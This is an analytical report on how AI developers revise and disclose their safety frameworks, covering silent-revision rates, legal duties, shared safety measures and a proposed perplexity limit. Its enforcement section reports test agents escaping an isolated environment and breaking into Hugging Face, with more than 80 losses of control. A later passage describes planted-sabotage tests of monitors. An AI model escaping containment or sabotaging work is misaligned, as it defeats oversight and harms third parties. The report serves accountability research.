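Anthropic's log and archive let readers compare the old and new wording of most of its dated goals. Changes to safety frameworks are usually harder to check. Developers tend to publish an account of their revisions, such as a blog post or changelog, but few people compare the two long documents line by line to see whether the account is complete. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, made this comparison for most of the industry and measured how much the companies had left out.

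### The silent revision rate

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced each commitment through twelve of these pairs. A commitment is any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The twelve pairs contained 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the later version.

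A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a given result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, while renumbering a section is not. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the company's own account would learn. If that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change is announced. If the company named the commitment, or its general type, but gave no direction or substance, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate then has two versions:

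strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Google DeepMind revised its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Zhu found 27 material changes, of which the company had announced 14, partially announced 10 and left out 3. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 48 per cent (13/27), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 11 per cent (3/27). These are the lowest rates of any revision in the study that came with an account of its changes. However, DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened its commitments and none of the six that weakened them.

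Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account of the changes, and together they contain 392 material changes. Of these, 64 per cent were silent on the strict standard and 30 per cent on the lenient standard. The difference, about a third of all changes, consists of cases where the company mentioned a type of commitment but did not say what had happened to it. For Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the pause pledge, the shares were slightly higher, at 67 and 31 per cent. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the pledge, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

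xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu treats the rate as undefined for these revisions, so they don't affect the headline figure. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

More worryingly, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict standard, 70 per cent of these changes were silent, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. If changes were omitted only because companies are large and specialised and nobody sees every small edit, both kinds should be silent about equally often. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits organisations that keep up a formal appearance for outsiders, but doesn't infer intent, since changelog writers may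 simply be proudest of the new parts.

### How far to trust the figures

On the lenient standard, companies were silent about 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. They therefore hint at both about equally often, but are vaguer about the weakenings. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could tell from this that the interval had changed, but not that it had doubled.

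The statistical evidence for the difference is also weaker than it looks. Zhu's test puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 2 per cent, but it treats every change as independent, and changes in one revision share the same authors and changelog. A cruder test counts each revision once. In seven of the eight revisions published with an account of the changes, weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Three of those seven revisions contain only four strengthened commitments each, and OpenAI's contains two. The pattern is probably real, but eight revisions are too few to establish its size.

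Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. Later checks also used Claude models, which is awkward because Anthropic is one of the seven companies, even if it made no difference. No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. The lenient rate was especially sensitive to judgment, falling from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The strict rate deserves more confidence because most of the disagreement was about what counts as a partial announcement.

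The rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a company loosens three related promises and describes them in one general sentence, counting by commitment gives three changes and counting by section gives one. By section, the strict rate falls to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20. Neither count is weighted by importance, so a trivial loosening counts as much as the loss of the pause pledge. All the figures cover only public text. A company might weaken its wording without changing what its engineers do, or keep a strong promise on paper and ignore it.

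Subject to those cautions, the study found that accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, but longer accounts were not clearly better than short ones. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, leaves out nothing. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, in February. Zhu traced one of those five revisions in full and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. By the strict standard, someone who read only the two prose summaries Anthropic published beside it would have missed two of those changes. Readers still have to judge which edits matter, because a redline marks a corrected date in the same way as a weakened promise.

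Version numbers don't reflect every change either. Developers altered the text of nine files without changing the version number. Most of the differences were typographical, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from the scope statement in version 1.1 of its framework, which then no longer covered a model that merely matched the most capable ones available.

### What scoring leaves out

Most assessments examine a single version of each framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (an exemplary commitment), and firm wording scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent,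 followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18.

Stelling and her co-authors deliberately set a demanding standard, so the low totals are unsurprising. Their comparison between companies is more useful, because it shows that a developer that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. That is a good answer to a company that calls stronger promises impractical. Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would accept, which is what a safety target most needs. All of them scored below 25 per cent on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions.

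Stelling and colleagues credit a company for having a process, whether or not the process is good. A developer can score well for setting a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The weights are also a matter of judgment. Their ranking puts Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more widely, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The assessors work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check it.

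They describe one case in which a score for a single version would have missed the most important fact. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber attacks, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI had not broken a promise, because the earlier document was only a draft. But a revision rule should prevent a company from removing a threshold a month after its model crosses it. This was also one of the four revisions that xAI never explained.

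Scoring can also show whether companies kept their promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on them from its public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

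A "no" in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. On the security of model weights, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) Some of those eleven may have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. A "yes" can be just as misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

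Vague wording also made the companies' promises hard to score. They had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned this point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hampers the detection of abuse. Two researchers scoring separately agreed on only 76 per cent of the indicators before they discussed them. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that it had been met. They also suggest a public report, for example after six months.

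### Duties to review and explain

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but two jurisdictions now attach legal duties to them. The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, they must also include a changelog with each update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

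California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

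New York's RAISE Act is similar. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to review their safety protocols every year and publish any material changes. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

Under both the EU Code and SB 53, the deadline for disclosing a change runs from when the company revises its framework, so the public has no right to notice beforehand. A company may weaken a central promise, follow the new version the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. The rules also do little to make frameworks more measurable. A December 2024 draft of the EU Code attached key performance indicators to individual measures, but the final text of July 2025 has none. The AI Office will therefore see each framework change but have no common set of figures for judging whether safety has improved.

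Zhu's main objection is that both regimes require companies to justify changes to a framework rather than list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. A company can satisfy the duty to justify with a paragraph about lessons learned. Even the EU's changelog need only describe how the framework changed, and a general phrase may be enough. Zhu proposes an additional duty to list every material change. Early evidence gives little reason to think that justification alone is enough. The strict silent rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. There is no visible improvement yet, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed.

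Anthropic goes somewhat further than California requires. It maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and promises a changelog as well as a justification within thirty days of any material update. But the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosted them, so readers can see the changes the company reports but cannot check them against the old text. A law requiring developers to list their changes would also need to require them to keep earlier versions available.

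### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "beta", in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. The second predates SB 53, but OpenAI published a justification and a changelog with it, so it is a fair test of what each of these contributes.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version of OpenAI's framework, promised a "sharper focus" on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for reducing them. OpenAI gave reasonable justifications, including lessons from its own testing and advice from outside experts. It also plainly disclosed one large change, which was that the framework would no longer cover the risk of models becoming dangerously persuasive. OpenAI would handle that risk through other policies.

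The picture from the two texts is different. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which ten were new commitments, two strengthened an old one and thirty weakened or removed one. OpenAI's changelog had twelve items. It clearly identified 18 of the changes, pointed vaguely at 14 and omitted 10. Three examples show the range:

- OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. The company listed this as item 11 of the changelog, so anyone who read that far would know.
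- The beta version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test models more deeply. In the second version only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remains, and OpenAI did not list the change.
- A footnote in the second version provides that models derived from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is not in the changelog either.

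Each of these changes may be defensible. Giving outside testers access takes time and carries security risks, and a company might have good reasons for wanting more control over it. But nobody can ask for those reasons without knowing about the change. A general justification covers only the changes the company has chosen to discuss, so it can be honest and still leave out the promise a particular reader cares about. A full list would include that promise, but a busy official would learn very little from 42 items about why OpenAI had rewritten the document. The justification and the list are more useful together, and a company that knows what it has changed can produce the list with little effort.

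The count of thirty may include mixed cases, because Zhu's rules classify a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these cases lowers the share of weakenings across all twelve pairs from 75 to 70 per cent. Two strengthened commitments could also matter more than thirty weakened ones, so OpenAI's description of the update as bringing stronger requirements could be right on balance. A list of the changes would have let readers judge that.

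In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was writing a third version of its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set years earlier. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the existing document dates from 2023. Three months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. It was still using the old danger levels on 5 November, when, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released a specialised hacking model to a small group of vetted customers.

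OpenAI's practices have moved ahead of its framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, monitoring all internal uses in which a model operates tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These precautions are substantial, but they appear in a blog post. If the same present-tense sentences were in the framework, they would count as commitments of the strongest kind in Zhu's scheme. Until OpenAI adds them to the framework, it can probably drop them without having to justify the change under California law.

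The post also says that OpenAI's decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. If the new framework uses "may" where the present one requires a review, the change would materially weaken the framework, and a company could easily omit it from a summary that emphasises stronger safeguards. OpenAI would have good reason to announce a compulsory review.

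### Whether a public statement can be enforced

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

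IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleges partly that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Neither claim depends on an AI-specific law. If the first succeeds, a company could be liable for a misleading reassurance in a blog post or an interview, whether or not it also appears in the company's safety framework.

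The statements at issue seem to describe current practice. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, although it had assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and with constant oversight. Such assurances can be compared with records of what happened. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

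OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major lab has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, and they may fail.

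The financial penalty could be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, though it would be far larger if the court counted every person who had read a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking a court order changing how the company works. The order would matter most for safety, because it could prohibit OpenAI from unilaterally abandoning a practice that had been voluntary.

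### Liability and precise targets

A cautious lawyer might conclude from this case that a company should avoid specific commitments. "We review every alert within an hour" is much easier to disprove than "we take safety seriously". SB 53 adds to this incentive because a company could be fined for violating any precise commitment in its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. They are right in principle, but companies still choose how much detail to include.

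Some developers have removed numbers from their frameworks. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold for automated AI research as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it dropped the figure and changed the comparison to "historical rates". xAI had set an undemanding standard, accepting a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this with general language about acceptable risk. Fear of liability could explain these changes, but so could numbers that had proved hard to measure or inconvenient. So far there is no good evidence that the law has made frameworks vaguer. DeepMind made its change before SB 53 took effect, and in Zhu's data the share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78 per cent before that date and 72 per cent after.

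A dated target probably carries less legal risk than a description of present practice. For example, a developer might announce that it investigates 80 per cent of serious alerts within an hour and aims to reach 95 per cent by next December. If the true figure today is 50 per cent, the first claim is false and a regulator can act on it. If the developer sincerely tries for 95 per cent, reaches 90 and publishes that result, it has missed its target without misleading anybody. The California suit is therefore a stronger reason to check reassuring claims about present practice than to avoid setting targets.

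Under SB 53, missing a numerical target in a company's safety framework might count as violating that framework, while missing the same target in a separate document might not. Anthropic keeps its dated goals in a roadmap, separate from its compliance framework. Regulators could reduce the need for this separation by publishing guidance that an honestly reported miss is not in itself a violation, and by reserving fines for companies that conceal or misreport a result or change a target without disclosing the change.

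## Shared measures and deadlines proposed for AI companies

A company that sets its own safety target can choose a measure that suits it, and it bears the burden of meeting the target alone. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of competition. A target that bound several companies could ease both problems. In the autumn of 2026, six American companies agreed on some common deadlines with the White House, while researchers and company leaders proposed common measures. The deadlines don't include a measure of safety, and no group of companies has yet agreed to be bound by any of the proposed measures.

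### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It is voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four promises at length. Each company will:

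- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people.

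The promises had no dates until 3 December, when officials and the companies met and agreed on some. The table combines CNA's (2026) account of the White House statement with one sentence that the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Deadline | Milestone | How a company could meet it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
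| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for work that starts much later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | Choose distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls | Write down what it already does |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance | Hold one short meeting |

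These are all process milestones, which a company meets by creating a body, hiring somebody or writing a document. They are reasonable first steps, because outsiders can't trust a safety figure until somebody independent has checked it, and a company with four weeks to hire an auditor can't easily put off the work.

The accord states an intended outcome, that models should not gain access to systems in unintended ways, but sets no measure, baseline, numerical target or deadline for it. All six companies could therefore meet every deadline in the table even if the number of such incidents doubled. They could have promised to count serious cases of unauthorised access per thousand long tasks, or to report what share of these cases their controls stopped in time. OpenAI evidently keeps some such count, since it gave California's attorney general a figure for its losses of control.

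The promised standards may not be shared ones either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a single auditor or testing method, although they will meet regularly to work on standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor writing about the accord calls for rules for his own profession, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. He has a business interest in this, but he's probably right. If six companies choose their own auditors and the auditors choose their own tests, the public will learn little about which company is safest, even if all six reports are good.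 The four promises also don't require companies to publish their reports.

The Cato Institute also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. This would work better for the December milestones than for the original accord, because a company with no auditor on 1 January has plainly missed its deadline, while it would be difficult to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

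The government will have an early chance to add an outcome measure. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Trump announced the group on 4 October, so the report should arrive around the time of the last deadlines.

### Measuring how much research AI does

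Developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research. If this makes progress much faster, safety work and human supervision could fall behind, and a shared target might need to account for that. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company also measures the share of AI activity that its monitoring covers and the share of computing power it uses for safety.

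These measures are all fractions, so they depend heavily on what the company counts. Suppose staff and Claude finish 100 tasks in a month and Claude leads 26 of them. If each of those 26 would have taken a person an hour and each of the others takes 40 hours, Claude led 26 per cent of the tasks but less than 1 per cent of the work by time. Companies would need a common rule for counting work before anyone could compare them. They would also need a common rater, since one developer's model may apply a looser standard than another's for what counts as leading. People from outside the company could re-rate a random sample at fairly low cost.

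The share of research that Claude leads would make a poor headline measure of safety. A rise in it is not harmful in itself, and a company could hold it down by having people slowly do work that a model does well. It would work better as the condition in an if-then commitment, such as a promise to add safeguards when the share reaches 50 per cent. The share of computing power spent on safety is a measure of effort, and a company could raise it by relabelling, because much of the work that makes a model follow instructions serves both safety and sales. Monitoring coverage is the best candidate of the three. The company controls it, more coverage is better, and it can rise in stages towards 100 per cent. Its weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the monitoring detects problems.

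Another measure could expose that weakness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics, one of which tests monitors directly. In a copy of the company's research environment, testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant hidden flaws, then report the percentage of attempts the monitors catch. This shows how well the company would detect sabotage, but not how often its models attempt it. A count of real incidents helps with that, though it can include only the incidents somebody noticed.

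The central idea of the paper is an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can move the gap in either direction. It may free researchers to check more work, or give them far more work to check and less understanding of it. The fourteen metrics therefore cover a wide range:

- Experiments compare AI systems with people on research tasks, test models for misaligned behaviour and track how much less computing power a given result takes each year.
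- Surveys ask staff how much AI helps them and what part it plays in high-stakes decisions.
- Operational records cover how researchers spend their time, how many faults remain in AI-produced work, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research.
- Company-wide figures include the number of researchers, the division of computing power between activities, and the list of actions AI systems may take without approval.

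Chan and his co-authors argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so people should read several metrics together. Their example is a company that increasingly uses AI for high-stakes decisions while the faults in its AI-produced work increase. Either change might be harmless alone, but the combination would be worrying.

The capital share, one of the proposed metrics, is computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. It should rise as machines replace people, but it can also rise without any automation. A company that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff has a capital share of 60 per cent. If it doubles its computing budget for a larger training run and keeps every researcher, the share rises to 75 per cent. A fault rate can also mislead. If reviewers miss faults in 2 per cent of 10,000 AI-written changes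 a month, and a year later in 1 per cent of 40,000, the rate has halved but the number of missed faults has doubled, from 200 to 400.

The paper also divides the work among companies, third parties and governments. Companies hold most of the data, and they can start with the easier metrics, such as headcount, capital share and permission lists, before attempting the laborious check for faults in past work. Third parties such as non-profit research groups can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, design surveys, and build time-tracking software that several companies could share. Governments can set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

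Industry totals would protect commercial secrets, and companies might well report more incidents if nobody could trace the incidents back to them. However, totals would be weak targets. If six companies jointly promise to halve their incidents, reductions at five of them can conceal that the sixth did nothing. A regulator would need to see each company's figures even if the public saw only the total.

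### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit on AI development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree not to pass a certain score until they can better understand and monitor what AI systems do.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then improve the resulting base model by other methods, such as rewarding correct answers (post-training). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

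log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

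Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The middle two columns below are calculated from his figures, assuming natural logarithms. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
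| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

He prefers this measure to tests of particular abilities because models soon master those tests, and because new abilities have tended to appear as the score fell. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI does, so no one has to decide whether people or AI led the work. He mainly fears that AI will make a series of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and that monitoring will not improve fast enough to keep up.

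The table doesn't indicate where a limit should go. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear near 0.7. He also points out that the score has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and that this floor is unknown. If the floor for this sample were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 15 per cent. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and developers would have to defend it on that basis.

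### Waiting for a milestone instead of a date

Most of the targets described so far have a deadline. Pachocki's limit would instead end when safety research reached a specific milestone. In the school kitchen, this would be a rule that the cook may not serve more than 400 lunches a day until 95 checks in 100 pass, so slow progress on hygiene would delay the kitchen's growth. With a dated pause, a company can wait for the end date without doing any safety work. A limit with a milestone also gives a company's commercial side a reason to want good monitoring, because the company needs better monitoring to get permission for a stronger model.

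Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This example would need to be much more precise. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Developers could settle these questions with the sabotage test described by Chan and colleagues. For instance, they might agree not to train a model below 0.70 until a monitor catches at least 95 per cent of the sabotage attempts that outside testers plant in realistic work, while raising few false alarms.

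Even a precise milestone would come under pressure, because everyone involved would want the monitor to pass while several companies waited at 0.70 with billions of dollars of hardware idle or doing less valuable work. The chosen test could also turn out to be impossible to pass, or irrelevant to the models then in use, which would keep the limit in force for no good reason. Scheduled reviews of the test would help, as long as the people who can change it don't also decide whether a monitor has passed. Pachocki wants a series of limits, so developers would face the same choices at each one.

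### Whether perplexity could support a limit

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the score. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the negative log probabilities) of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models 0.2, or about 0.29 bits per byte in base 2. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, recommended bits per byte for this reason in a reply collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft was also the first company other than OpenAI to report a score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser (the program that splits up text)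 and OpenAI let it use the same test sample.

Using bits per byte would not correct for differences in training data. A sample of OpenAI's code probably favours models trained on similar code, and Pachocki concedes that performance on code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A common test would need fresh text of several kinds, held by someone outside the companies.

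A company gaming a limit on capability would want its score to look worse, whereas under most targets it would want it to look better. It could keep its score at 0.71 by leaving text that resembles the test out of its training data, even as its model became far more capable at everything else. Keeping the test text secret and varied would make this harder but probably not impossible.

Progress after pretraining is a more serious problem. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress between them must have come from post-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less computing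 power for pretraining than its predecessor. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's score, most of the following three years' progress could still have happened. Perplexity looks more informative now, because scores have been falling quickly since GPT-5.3. But a binding limit on pretraining would push companies back towards post-training, which the limit doesn't cover. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", and a workable agreement would depend on them.

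Verification is hard because the most important models are unreleased. Outsiders would need access to every large base model, including abandoned ones, to know that none had passed the limit. One advantage of perplexity is that developers track it throughout training and can often forecast the final score. An inspector could therefore warn of a breach weeks before it happened, whereas a test of dangerous abilities usually can't be run until the model is trained. An evaluator working inside the company could measure each model's perplexity and publish only the score.

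The published replies were mostly favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and urged other companies to publish theirs. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because much of recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called on Anthropic to release its own scores. Mowshowitz agreed, but noted that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December. Securities law may therefore delay the exchange of information that companies need to set a shared limit.

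### Who would set and revise the measures

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by late 2026 or early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The body would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies were still considering whether it should also assess models itself. They had approached two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders.

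The body would reportedly be independent of government control. In July, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had instead suggested a standards body backed by the US government. He compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. That authority can't simply relax its own rules, because most rule changes need approval from a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A body that answered only to its founding companies would have no such check, so they could agree to weaken a benchmark that had become inconvenient for all of them.

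Legislation would move the decision further from the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this an early outline. The last two elements can't work without shared measures, because regulators would need an agreed way to measure the speed they are limiting. If these elements became law, Congress or an agency would presumably decide when the limits changed, and would have to explain its decisions to people outside the AI companies.

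A law would also avoid an antitrust objection to voluntary limits. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to build better products may well be one. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Publishing scores on a common test probably carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a limit, so companies may go no further than measurement unless Congress imposes a limit or grants an antitrust exemption.

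ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise thinks companies should solve safety as an engineering problem. Both companies nevertheless signed the White House accord, and Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). His positions are consistent because the accord lets each company choose its own controls and auditor.

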